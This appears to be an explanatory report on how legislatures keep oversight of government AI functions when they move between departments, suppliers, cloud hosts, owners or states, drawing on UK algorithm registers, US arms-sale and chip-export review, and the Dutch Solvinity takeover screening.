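# Parliamentary oversight when AI functions move between developers, cloud providers or states

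## What moves in a transfer and who oversees it

Parliamentary oversight is how a legislature (a parliament or congress, including its committees) checks the executive's use of its powers and money. The executive (the government and its agencies) increasingly uses artificial intelligence in this work. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reports that 37% of the UK government bodies that replied to its survey had deployed AI and another 37% were piloting or planning it, though those figures are already old. Few agencies run AI entirely in-house. They buy models from companies, rent computers from cloud providers, and sometimes hand the whole job to another agency or another country. The officials questioned by the original agency's oversight committee can then lack the information needed to answer.

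An AI function is a task that an AI system performs for an institution, such as flagging doubtful benefit claims. An agency can replace the system and keep the same function. A transfer is any change in who owns, runs, hosts, supplies or is legally responsible for the function.

### The parts that move separately

Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, sort the components of an AI system into data, models, programs and infrastructure, and ask who creates, hosts and uses each one. One organisation may fill every role, or a dozen may share them. The paper's inventory is for people concerned about bad outputs. A legislature also has to track money, staff, ownership rights and legal responsibility, because these matter for public law and budgets.

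An invented ministry of social affairs scores benefit claims for likely fraud so that investigators know which files to open first. In year one, a company, Alder, supplies the model, and ministry staff run it in the ministry's own data centre. In year two, the ministry moves the whole system to a commercial cloud. In year three, Alder's contract runs out, and a competitor, Birch, wins the next one and brings its own model.

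| Part | What it is | Year one | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and code | The numbers a model learns in training, and the software around them | Alder's | Birch's |
| Intellectual property | The right to copy, alter, inspect or sell the model | Alder, with a licence for the ministry | Birch, with a licence for the ministry |
| Operation | Daily running, updates, the score that triggers an investigation | Ministry staff | Birch's engineers |
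| Hosting | The computers that hold the model and its logs | Ministry data centre | Cloud company |
| Data | Claims that train and feed the model | Ministry holds it | Ministry controls it, the cloud company stores it, Birch works on it |
| Staff | The people who know why the system behaves as it does | Ministry analysts, Alder's engineers | Birch's engineers, fewer analysts |
| Budget | The money the legislature voted | Fraud budget line | Same line |
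| Legal responsibility | The duty to answer for decisions on claims | Ministry | Ministry |

A committee normally sees only the bottom two rows, which have not changed, so the ministry can repeat last year's paragraph in its annual report. But a claimant might complain in year three about a wrong flag from year one. By then, Alder, which owns the model that produced the flag, no longer has a contract, and the logs may have been lost in the move to the cloud.

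Buying an AI system does not necessarily give a government access to its source code or algorithms. *Public procurement of artificial intelligence systems* (Hickok, 2022) notes that US federal purchasing rules exclude both from the "form, fit and function" data that describe a product to the government. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that recording a downstream body as owner does not by itself make that body responsible for layers it cannot control. In Britain, however, liability seems to move downstream in practice. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises the fact that large developers are free to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less able to prevent harm.

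### Four kinds of transfer

Transfers between public bodies are the most visible. On 22 July 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Cabinet Office takes over AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, while the culture department takes over the Government Digital Service (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Project Maven, the US military's image-analysis programme, has also moved between defence bodies.

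When the supplier changes, the public body stays the same, as with Alder and Birch. Sometimes the contract sets in advance when a change can happen. Palantir's contract for the Federated Data Platform, a health-service data system, has a break clause. According to the UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), ministers have neither committed to using the clause nor ruled it out.

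A supplier can also get a new owner, as TikTok's American business did. The contract, staff and servers may all stay the same, and the customer may have no say. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes links in which one organisation supplies another from links of ownership and control. It maps about 9,700 organisations using more than 13,000 public documents. Public documents omit private deals, according to the paper, so a committee cannot rely on the press to report a change of owner.

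The last kind of transfer moves the function to another state or an international body. A legislature usually cannot summon a foreign official, and a foreign partner may forbid the home government from passing on what it knows.

### The tools

A committee may examine only the bodies or subjects in its remit. Within that remit, some information arrives without a request because a law creates a reporting duty, an obligation to give the legislature or a regulator stated facts at set times or after set events. Other information comes only when somebody asks. In January 2026, a minister was asked in a written question how many AI tools British departments had in live use and how the government enforced its transparency rules. Four weeks later, the minister replied that no single reporting mechanism counted every tool (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*).

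Control over the budget gives a legislature more leverage. According to DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of security services, parliament's functions include making the laws that set each security body's mandate and approving, amending or rejecting the security budget. Audit offices check how the executive spent the money and report their findings to the legislature.

An inquiry by the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises public spending across all departments, shows several of these tools used in sequence. The audit office published its survey in March 2024. The Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) then records the heads of DSIT and the Cabinet Office appearing at the same hearing, with the head of the audit office in attendance. Hearing from both was sensible because a government AI unit had recently moved from one department to the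 other, and neither head could refer members to the other. The committee reported in March 2025, and its *Use of AI in Government* (2024) inquiry page lists government responses in July and September and a follow-up letter in November. British committees can only recommend, so much of the pressure they exert comes from this slow correspondence.

Officials brief a few members confidentially on secret programmes. These members may not repeat what they hear, so they can do little with it in public. According to a handbook from the Inter-Parliamentary Union and DCAF, secrecy rules, technical subject matter and complicated organisation make it hard for members to oversee security bodies without independent research and expertise.

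### Public registers of algorithms

Some governments publish a register of the algorithms they use. A committee can detect many transfers with little effort by comparing an old register entry with the present arrangement. Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (ATRS, 2023), an entry in the UK register should name the responsible organisation, team and senior official, and each supplier and its part in the tool. It should also describe the models, the maintenance arrangements and the supplier's access to data. These details cover most of the rows in the table above.

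Whether a tool needs a transparency record depends on who uses it and for what. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies to departments and to arm's-length bodies that provide public services or routinely deal with the public. It requires records only for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting people or interact directly with the public. The same text-recognition software needs a record when it digitises application forms for a government service, but not when it digitises an archive.

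A transfer can take a tool off the register even if its code doesn't change. According to DSIT's *Response* to an information request, police forces had no duty to file and had submitted two records in total. If the ministry handed its fraud model to a police unit, the next version might never appear on the register. A team that retires a tool should mark the old record "Retired", which leaves a trace of the tool but doesn't identify the new holder.

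Coverage has improved, from 33 records in March 2025 to 125 a year later, but Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026) counted only 11 that mention fraud. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government kept its promise to publish, by the end of 2025, every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025. The promise did not cover the departments' associated public bodies. Enforcement is also weak. As Murray told Parliament, the standard is a policy, not a law, and it works through spending controls, under which a team must commit to publishing before it receives funds. A change of host within an existing budget might not trigger that check. Judging by Australia, legal duties don't guarantee disclosure either. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that the country's information commissioner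 reviewed 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found four that disclosed doing so.

### Regulators and courts

A regulator applies a particular law to whoever falls under it, including companies. A court settles disputes that people bring to it, usually after the harm has happened, and can grant them a remedy. A legislature seldom helps an individual claimant, but it can ask why the ministry scores claims at all, and it can change the law. It also oversees the regulators. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026) describes how Ireland spread AI supervision across 15 sectoral regulators, with a new AI Office to co-ordinate them, and how the Irish parliament's AI committee recommended strengthening those bodies.

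In *The Inscrutable Code?*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) doubt that either Parliament or the courts can currently cope with automated government in Britain. They object that scrutiny tends to start only after something has visibly gone wrong. They would require impact assessments before the government buys or finishes designing a system, and would bring algorithmic audits into judicial review so that judges understand the systems they are reviewing.

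### Institution, function or system

Whether scrutiny survives a transfer depends largely on what it attaches to, and the choice comes back at every later step of the work.

Most legislatures attach oversight to institutions. The Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration?*, an older American memo, describes the two congressional intelligence committees as having jurisdiction over the 16 agencies that then made up the intelligence community. This approach has strong advantages, because somebody identifiable has to answer and the committee may ask about everything the body does, including AI the committee has never heard of. In the benefits example, the committee keeps its authority when the cloud provider and the supplier change, though it may not notice either change. It loses that authority when the function moves to a body outside its list.

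Promises get lost in the same way. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), DSIT told the Public Accounts Committee in May 2026 that most of its deadlines on AI recommendations had slipped to autumn or later. Its top official, Mian (2026), wrote again on 14 July, eight days before the government announced the department's break-up. The committee published the letter on 3 September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (Public Accounts Committee, 2026), when the department that had given the undertakings was already due to be broken up. Because the committee covers all public spending, it can take the matter up with DSIT's successors, whereas a committee that oversaw only DSIT would have had a weaker claim to do so.

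Oversight assigned by function continues when the task moves to another body or supplier. Ireland's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence comes close to this model. Most Irish committees mirror a single department, but this one covers the use of AI across all of them. A committee like that would keep its authority if the fraud model moved from the social affairs ministry to the tax authority, or if Birch replaced Alder. But a ministry can split the task in two or rename fraud scoring "case prioritisation", and then somebody has to argue that it is still the same function. The Irish committee also began with a mandate of only two and a half years, so it could end before the systems it oversees are retired.

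Rules can also attach to the system itself. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that ties evidence and limits on use to a system's components, with purchase contracts that require the vendor to supply an updated export at each release. Such rules could still apply to Alder's model after it moved to a new host or owner. They would not apply to Birch's model, a different system doing the same job, unless the ministry wrote them into the new contract. By the paper's own account, a ledger achieves little without audit rights and someone to enforce them.

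### Flexibility, secrecy and continuity

Ministers have reasonable grounds for wanting discretion over where functions go. The Cabinet Office defended the 2026 changes as a way of putting technology functions where they would have the most direct effect. Governments also need to be able to drop a bad supplier, and committees agree. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) criticised the public sector's dependence on a few firms such as Palantir, Microsoft and AWS. A procedure so burdensome that nobody dares to move a function would make that dependence worse.

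The case for secrecy is strongest where disclosure would defeat a system's purpose. For example, a fraudster who knows what triggers a flag can avoid it. National security can justify broader secrecy, and the UK government's *PPN 025 Protecting the UK's national security through public procurement* lets departments set aside competition and transparency requirements in whole or in part. Still, the government's guidance on its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is that publishing a record with some fields redacted is generally better than publishing nothing, and that obscurity is a weak defence against hackers. Information too sensitive for a register can be shared with legislators in a confidential briefing, so none of these concerns justifies moving a function without telling the legislature at all.

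The legislature's case for continuous oversight rests mostly on the fact that harm from a scoring system surfaces late, and people leave in the meantime. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised false welfare debts, had been over for about three years when a royal commission found in 2023 that its automated income averaging did not comply with social security law. In Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, warns that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random. If the staff have gone and the old supplier is out of contract, a committee that has to start again with each new holder may find nobody left who can explain the decisions it is asking about.

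## Getting notice of a transfer in time to act

A committee can examine a transfer only if it knows about it. In the invented benefits ministry, no rule required officials to tell the legislature about the move to the cloud or the switch from Alder to Birch, so both could happen without notice. A legislature can require notice after a transfer, require notice and a waiting period before it, or require its own approval first.

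### Three rules and what they cost

Under the first rule, the ministry moves the function and then reports it, say within 30 days. This causes no delay, and nobody outside the executive hears about a deal while the parties are still negotiating. But by the time the committee can ask questions, the ministry has signed the contract and moved the data, so undoing the transfer means paying for a second one.

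Under a notice-and-wait rule, the ministry tells the legislature what it has decided and then waits a fixed time before acting. If the legislature does nothing, the transfer goes ahead. Everyone knows the length of the delay in advance and can plan around it. The deal is somewhat less secret, because at least a few members and their staff learn of it before it closes.

Prior approval reverses that default, so the function stays where it is until the legislature approves the transfer. A busy legislature can then block a transfer by not finding time for it, even if the ministry is trying to leave a failing supplier. Members also need reasons before they vote, and it is hard to give them to a whole chamber in private. Once members have approved a move, they may be less willing to criticise it later.

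Agencies often change suppliers and hosts, and most of these changes are harmless, so notice-and-wait is probably the best general rule for AI functions. But it only helps if the legislature can act before the waiting period ends. The United States has dealt with this problem in its arms trade for half a century.

### How Congress reviews arms exports

Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president must notify Congress before the government concludes a large weapons sale or licenses a company to make such a sale. The notice goes to the Speaker of the House and the foreign affairs committees of both chambers. The thresholds below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024).

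| Buyer | Wait (calendar days) | Major defence equipment | Other defence articles and services | Design and construction (government sales only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO and its members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel, New Zealand | 15 | $25 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| All others | 30 | $14 million | $50 million | $200 million |

The review period continues while Congress is in recess. The same review applies when a buyer wants to pass American equipment on to another country. If the government upgrades an item before delivery so that it is more sensitive than the original notice described, the president must report and justify the change at least 45 days before delivery. This reporting duty lasts ten years from the first notice, and a large enough upgrade counts as a new sale.

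A rule for AI functions could borrow the upgrade clause almost unchanged, since a supplier may well replace a model between signing the contract and installing the software. The price thresholds would work less well, because a licence for software that decides which benefit claimants to investigate could easily cost less than $14 million.

Much of the negotiation happens before the formal notice. Since 1976 the executive has given the committees a confidential early warning, which now comes 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. Members can ask for briefings and place a "hold" if they have serious concerns. The State Department generally does not send formal notice while a hold stands, according to its inspector general, but no law requires it to wait. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, notes that in February 2025 the Trump administration bypassed a committee hold and formally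 notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. After that, the committee could only try to pass a resolution against the sales.

### Why blocking a sale usually takes two-thirds of both chambers

Under the law of the 1970s, Congress originally had an easier way to block an arms sale: a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass but which does not go to the president. The Supreme Court ended this kind of congressional veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In that case, the House of Representatives had voted to reverse the suspension of a man's deportation, under a statute that let either chamber do so alone. The Court held that a vote changing someone's legal rights is legislation, so it must pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto. A concurrent resolution against an arms sale does not meet the requirement to go to the president.

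Congress therefore rewrote the arms law in 1986 to use a joint resolution of disapproval, which goes to the president like any bill. The president, who has usually just proposed the sale, can be expected to veto the resolution. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The 2019 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* describes passing the legislation and overriding the presumed veto as two obstacles.

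Congress has never blocked an arms sale through a resolution of disapproval. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval Under the Arms Export Control Act* counts 172 concurrent and 102 joint resolutions introduced since 1974.

The 30-day window can also close before Congress has a chance to override a veto. Suppose a senator introduces a resolution on the first day. The Senate committee has ten days to report on it. If it doesn't, a supporter can move to take the resolution from the committee. The Senate may then debate it for up to ten hours, so a vote could come around day 12. The arms law doesn't give House members a similar way to bypass their committee. If the House took as long as the Senate, it would vote around day 23. The president then has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the resolution, which could run past the end of the window.

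Congress can still pass a law to block a sale at any time until delivery, which for a large weapon may be years away. A legislature that applied the American rule to hosted software would have much less time to act, because a supplier can move a model to new servers within days.

Congress's review of arms sales has had more effect than its record of zero blocked sales suggests. The Congressional Research Service credits strong opposition in Congress with changing the timing and content of some sales, and thinks it may have dissuaded presidents from proposing others. Nobody can count the sales presidents never proposed, because they leave little trace. The president can skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency, and the Service discusses such waivers for sales to Saudi Arabia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates in 2019, Israel in 2023, and Ukraine in 2022 and 2024.

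### Bills that would review exports of AI chips

Several members of Congress have backed bills to require a similar review for exports of the advanced chips that train and run AI models. Exporting chips moves the computing power an AI function needs, though it does not by itself move the function from one institution to another. These bills have brought notice-and-wait for AI close to becoming law.

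In December 2025, after the Trump administration said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded by introducing the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025). The bill would require the Commerce Department to send two committees a copy of each licence application at least 30 days before approving it. The notice would identify the chips, the quantity, the end user and the licence conditions. Officials would also have to certify that the buyer would not support the military or intelligence services of a "country of concern", a list headed by China, and attach the analysis behind that judgement. During the 30 days, Congress could pass a joint resolution against the licence, using the Senate's fast-track procedure for arms sales.

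Mast's bill applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. It covers any recipient whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in a country of concern, so a Chinese firm could not avoid review by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. The bill uses technical performance to determine which chips need a licence, which avoids the problem with price thresholds.

The committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. In April, Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) led a Senate version, the U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). It keeps the 30-day wait but extends it to 60 days for notices sent between 10 July and 7 September, so that an administration cannot let the period expire over the summer. But its section on notices does not provide for a joint resolution or a fast-track vote. Congress could still legislate against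 a licence, but opponents in the leadership or the committees would find it much easier to prevent a floor vote.

For the most powerful chips, the Senate bill replaces notice-and-wait with a ban. The Commerce Department must refuse every licence for chips above a higher performance line, with no emergency waiver. In practice this works like prior approval, because a sale would need either a new law or a looser definition of these chips, which the bill allows only after two years and under several conditions.

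Khawam argues for using notice-and-wait even for these chips, because legislative inertia can keep a ban in place after the reasons for it have gone, while a review can adapt. The objection is that a review is too weak if stopping anything takes a veto-proof majority, and the record on arms sales supports this objection. Khawam's answer depends on informal holds, which let the executive drop a proposal quietly once it learns that Congress objects. The bill has no informal stage, and Khawam thinks writing one into law would defeat the purpose, because informal holds work only while both branches want them to. In March 2026 that cooperation seemed unlikely, because David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had publicly agreed with a post calling the bill an assault on presidential authority.

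The White House has since softened. By November its officials were adding their own provisions to restrict Chinese firms' use of American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). These provisions close a gap in export rules, under which Congress gets no notice when a Chinese company rents computing time in a third country, because the company receives no shipment.

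The bill is now included in the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require a way of tracking the location of exported chips, and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. In July, Senator Jim Banks' office announced in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) that all three were likely to enter the Senate's version. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose consent was needed had agreed to keep them in the final package. Neither chamber had yet passed it.

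The bill looks likely to pass, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. It is less certain what notice Congress would get. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling chips in the class above the H200, plus limits on remote access. A committee clerk should check whether the final text keeps the 30-day notice for individual licences and includes a fast-track vote.

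### Solvinity: a dated example

DigiD is the login that people in the Netherlands use for public services such as tax and student finance. It is not an AI system, but the Dutch record of the case is unusually full, so it is possible to compare, date by date, what officials and members of parliament knew. Solvinity, a Dutch cloud company, hosts DigiD for Logius, the government agency that runs it.

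In March 2025 Solvinity told the director of Logius, under embargo, that Solvinity's owner was looking for a buyer. A director at the justice ministry heard in April. In May, the company let the Logius director tell a few people at the interior ministry. Van Marum (2026), then a junior interior minister, gave these dates in written answers to a member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. The company also asked whether the government might want to buy it, but the government did not consider doing so.

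On 5 November 2025 the media reported that Kyndryl, an American IT company, would take over Solvinity. The two ministries learned the buyer's name the same day. Officials had known for about eight months that Solvinity might be sold, but the embargo kept them from telling the House.

Kyndryl notified the Investment Screening Bureau of the deal on 21 November. Many countries have a similar office, which examines takeovers for threats to national security or other public interests and can advise ministers to stop them. In the letter that the Tweede Kamer (2025) published 24 days later, on 15 December, Van Marum told members that the competition authority was reviewing the deal, but said only that the usual security screening would follow if the deal fell within its scope. Van Marum may not have known about the notification, since the bureau works under a different ministry, but the House did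 not learn from this letter that the time limit for screening was already running.

Members got a public technical briefing on 21 January 2026 and a fuller letter on 10 February, the day before their debate. In the letter, which the Tweede Kamer (2026) published, Van Marum confirmed that the bureau was screening the deal. Van Marum wrote that an investigation typically takes about 45 days, that complex ones often take more than 120, and that one had taken 309. The government's lawyers had concluded that US laws that apply abroad would cover Solvinity once Kyndryl owned it. Van Marum assured members that the takeover would not go through until both reviews were complete.

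The debate on 11 February came 98 days after the news. The Tweede Kamer's transcript, *Verkoop cloudbedrijf dat DigiD en MijnOverheid host aan een buitenlandse techgigant*, shows that members disagreed about how far to go. The governing VVD party wanted the minister to stop the takeover but warned that the House might damage the legal case if members chose the instrument. A member of the JA21 party objected that intervening so late would make the Dutch state look unreliable to investors. A cross-party motion by Stoffer, Heutink and colleagues (2026), *Motie van het lid Stoffer c.s*, asked the government not to allow the takeover until the review had ruled out all risk to digital sovereignty, and to report the outcome to the House.

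On 16 April the newspaper *de Volkskrant* published an employee's warning that the takeover endangered national security. The employee, who worked on privacy, feared that DigiD could fail or that someone could misuse personal data. The article also mentioned a security analysis that members did not have, and the digital affairs committee asked for it by email the next day. Eric van der Burg, who had by then taken over the interior portfolio, replied four days later in the Ministerie van BZK's *Kabinetsreactie op spoedverzoek Commissie Digitale Zaken op bericht Volkskrant d.d. 16 april* (2026). He refused to publish the analysis because it contained technical details about how the systems worked, but he let members read it in confidence. In the government's defence, the analysis was part of a wider risk assessment that officials had not finished, but members saw it only after an employee had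 gone to a newspaper.

The government banned the takeover on 25 May, 185 days after the notification. Willemijn Aerdts, the junior economics minister, informed the House by letter the next day (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The bureau had found a possible risk to the public interest and advised a complete ban, but Aerdts attributed the timing to serious recent signs that the companies were about to complete the deal. That is hard to reconcile with the assurance in February. A committee that relies on a waiting period should ask what legally prevents the companies from completing the deal early.

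### Why the government kept the screening confidential

The bureau's policy is not to comment publicly on notifications, investigations or decisions unless the government bans a takeover outright. Members therefore learned of the Solvinity decision partly because it was a ban. Had the government cleared the deal, with or without conditions, the bureau would have kept the result private under this policy, although members had asked for it in the motion. Investment screening gives ministers notice and time to act, but a legislature gets neither unless ministers pass the information on.

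Members later asked to see the bureau's full advice. Aerdts (2026) refused in June because the file contained confidential business information, information that companies had given to a regulator, and material related to national security. Aerdts argued that publishing it could harm the interests the law protects. The House had instead been able to attend a confidential briefing on the procedure.

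These are good reasons for withholding the advice, but weaker reasons for withholding the fact that a review exists. The February letter shows this, because Van Marum publicly confirmed the review more than three months before the decision. A sensible rule would give the responsible committee, in confidence, the date of a notification, the public service affected and the expected decision date. That would reveal no business secrets or security analysis, and here it would have given the House 185 days, about six times the American window for arms sales.

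### What the House changed

The motion's sponsors got the outcome they wanted, but it is hard to say how much they contributed. The investigation began before the House had debated anything. The bureau had to apply the criteria in the telecommunications act, which gives it its powers, and Aerdts told members that digital autonomy, the main theme of their debate, is not a separate criterion in that act. The motion had asked for a review under a different law, the general investment-screening law. Cleary Gottlieb's *Dutch Government Blocks Kyndryl’s Acquisition of Solvinity in First-Ever Telecom FDI Prohibition* (2026) describes the decision as the first ban under the telecoms regime, and the Reuters reporters van den Berg and Sterling add that the bureau had never before stopped an American takeover.

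Political pressure may have made it harder for a minister to accept the deal with conditions. The public record cannot show whether it did. A minister who admitted to banning a takeover because the House wanted it would give the buyer a legal argument against the ban, so the official reasons would look the same whatever role the House played. The ban has held so far. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, a Dutch court rejected a request to suspend it.

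The House had a clearer effect on what its members were told. Their questions produced the dates from March to May 2025, confirmation that screening was under way and access to the security analysis. In response to a motion the House had adopted, the government also offered a confidential briefing on the ban. Van Marum promised a procedure for passing on news that a critical supplier might change hands, but as described, it would inform the senior officials and ministers of the departments involved, not the House. Unless members ask to be included, they could again learn of a sale from the press.

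### Signs of a transfer when no notice comes

A committee can start with procurement records, where a new tender, a contract extension or a change in the type of procedure can indicate that a function is about to move, or that the agency has decided it cannot move yet. Logius extended its Solvinity contract on 6 May 2026, less than three weeks before the ban, because it could not complete a tender and a handover by August. The contract now ends in August 2028 at the latest. Aerdts expects a handover to take 6 to 12 months, so Logius needs to pick a supplier between August 2027 and February 2028, and a committee can plan for those months now. It may have to ask for the details, because Logius plans to use a procurement law for defence and security contracts, and less information is usually published about sensitive tenders.

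Contracts can also require notice. Under the Dutch government's standard IT terms, a public body may end a contract if control of the supplier changes substantially. When the Solvinity news broke, nobody seemed sure whether the relevant contracts included these or similar terms, and the government's lawyers were still checking in December. A committee could ask every agency, before a sale, whether its contracts include such terms. It could also ask for contracts that require the supplier to report a planned change of owner early enough for the agency to tell the legislature.

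Budget documents are better at showing moves between public bodies. If fraud scoring passes from the social affairs ministry to the tax authority, one budget should shrink and the other grow. When only the supplier or host changes, the total can stay the same, as it did in the invented ministry. A shift from salaries to bought-in services within the same budget line is then a more useful clue. But budgets come out only once a year, and many are not detailed enough to show these changes.

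Merger filings can reveal a change of owner while there is still time to ask about it. Competition authorities often announce the deals they are reviewing, and in the Dutch case the government confirmed the competition review while it was still writing about security screening in conditional terms. *Concerns about acquisition of Solvinity are not related to competition*, published by the competition authority ACM, also recorded that public-sector customers feared interference in government IT services under American ownership. ACM still approved the deal, because such fears fall outside a competition test. A committee should therefore use these filings for names and dates, and treat approval as a finding on competition only.

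Staff often know about a transfer first. The *Volkskrant* article prompted the committee to obtain, within days, a document it had not seen in the previous five months. But Van der Burg called it undesirable that information from a classified document had apparently reached the media, and an employee who speaks to a newspaper takes a considerable personal risk. A committee that wants to hear earlier needs its own confidential channel, with staff cleared to receive secret material and a lawful way for officials to use it. The employee in this case had also proposed a legal solution, which the government's lawyers examined and rejected. With such a channel, the committee could have asked them why before the story reached the press.

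## Settling which committee follows the function

Notice of a transfer helps only if it reaches a committee with the right to act on it. That depends mostly on how the legislature set each committee's remit and who must agree to change it.

### How a legislature fixes a remit

Some committees get their remit from a statute. This protects the remit, because the government can't narrow it without a new law, but widening it also requires one. If the statute lists bodies by name and ministers move a task to an unlisted body, the committee loses oversight of that task until the legislature amends the act.

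Most committees get their remit from standing orders, the rules that a chamber makes for itself. In the House of Commons, Standing Order No. 152 gives each main department a committee, which may examine the spending, administration and policy of that department and its associated public bodies. A function that moves to another department therefore moves to another committee automatically. But the new committee starts without the old one's contacts and working knowledge, and it may have other priorities. If the government abolishes a whole department, the Commons has to rewrite the order. After the government broke up its business department in February 2023, the House didn't rearrange its committees until the spring.

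A committee can also agree its remit with the executive in a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that both sides can change whenever they agree to. An exchange of letters may be enough. But the executive can keep a body out of the remit by not answering.

| Remit set by | What happens when a function leaves a listed body | Who can hold up a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Statute that names bodies | The committee loses it | Anyone able to delay a bill |
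| Standing orders that follow departments | The new department's committee gains it | The chamber, if the department itself has gone |
| Memorandum with the executive | The committee loses it until both sides agree | The executive, by doing nothing |
| Statute that names a subject | The committee keeps it | Officials who argue that the function now belongs to another subject |

### The promise to keep the committee's remit up to date

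The UK's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) oversees the intelligence services. Its nine members, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, see highly classified material and take evidence in private. The Institute for Government's *The Intelligence and Security Committee* notes that, unlike ordinary select committees, the ISC was created by an Act of Parliament and needs the prime minister's clearance before it can publish its reports. The prime minister also nominates its members, although they elect their own chair.

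The Justice and Security Act 2013 places MI5, MI6 and GCHQ within the remit of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee. A memorandum between the committee and the prime minister adds other bodies. In 2013 it covered the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the National Security Secretariat, both in the Cabinet Office, as well as Defence Intelligence and the Home Office's Homeland Security Group.

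As the bill went through Parliament, ministers presented the memorandum as the part that would keep up with change. The government told the Lords that the ISC should oversee "substantively all of central Government's intelligence and security activities", now and in the future. The security minister told MPs that one reason to prefer an agreement to a statute was that departments reorganise and may take over one another's functions from year to year.

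Twelve years later the government had not updated the memorandum, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). In that time the committee had gained oversight of one more body, the National Cyber Force, which the foreign and defence secretaries added by letter in April 2020. Ministers could therefore add a body easily when they wanted to.

Meanwhile, in 2018 the government adopted the Fusion Doctrine, which gives security tasks to departments that traditionally had few of them, such as those for business and education. The ISC's memorandum lists none of the new teams doing this work. Formally, they answer to the select committees for their departments, but the ISC argues that those committees lack the secure computers, storage and vetted staff to examine the work fully.

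### The Investment Security Unit

The ISC's main example is the Investment Security Unit, the British counterpart of the Dutch bureau that screened the Solvinity deal. AI is one of the sectors where buyers must notify the government, so the unit would probably review a foreign purchase of a company like Alder, the supplier in the benefits example.

The unit began work in January 2022 inside the business department. It answered to four secretaries of state in the year to March 2023 (Clifford Chance, *The UK's National Security and Investment Regime*, 2023). The government then dismantled the department and moved the unit to the Cabinet Office (Morrison Foerster, *April 2023 Update on the UK's Investment Screening Regime*, 2023). There it joined the National Security Secretariat, which the ISC oversees.

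The government made a separate agreement with the Commons business committee for scrutiny of the unit, although the organisation chart would suggest that the ISC had gained it. The Cabinet Office's *Memorandum of Understanding concerning Parliamentary scrutiny* (March 2023) covers how the committee gets access to information about the unit and how it must handle it. A committee notice in Wired-Gov's *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries* describes the agreement as giving members the information they need. The committee's successor, the Business and Trade Committee, kept responsibility for scrutinising the unit.

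The ISC replies that nobody has adequately explained how a select committee can scrutinise the unit without routine access to classified information. Both committees have a stake in the answer, so neither's view settles the matter. The ISC's objection seems strongest for individual cases, because the unit works with the intelligence agencies and its reasons for clearing or blocking a takeover will often be secret. The business committee is better placed to ask whether the screening takes too long or discourages investment, and it can publish its conclusions without the prime minister's clearance. The two committees could divide the work this way if the government added the unit's case files to the ISC's memorandum.

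### Section 93 and the duty to consider

The National Security Act 2023 created new powers against hostile activity by foreign states. While it was still a bill, the Lords passed an amendment that would have obliged the prime minister to amend the memorandum to account for changes in intelligence or security activities resulting from the Act (Commons debate in Parallel Parliament, 2023). The government opposed the amendment, then at a late stage offered a weaker version, which became section 93.

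Section 93 requires "consideration" of whether to alter or replace the memorandum, beginning within six months of the relevant part of the Act coming into force in December 2023. The government's letter to the Intelligence and Security Committee arrived just before that deadline. The committee gives the date as 28 May 2024, four days after the parliamentary session ended and two days before Parliament dissolved for a general election. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2025) gives 23 May. On either date the committee had almost no time to reply, because its members lost their posts at the dissolution. The new committee first met on 18 December.

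According to the letter, the government had begun its consideration and would welcome the committee's views "in due course". That was arguably enough to comply with section 93, which sets a date for starting but none for finishing. The section also covers only changes arising from the 2023 Act, so even a prompt and generous review would have missed the Investment Security Unit, which a different act created.

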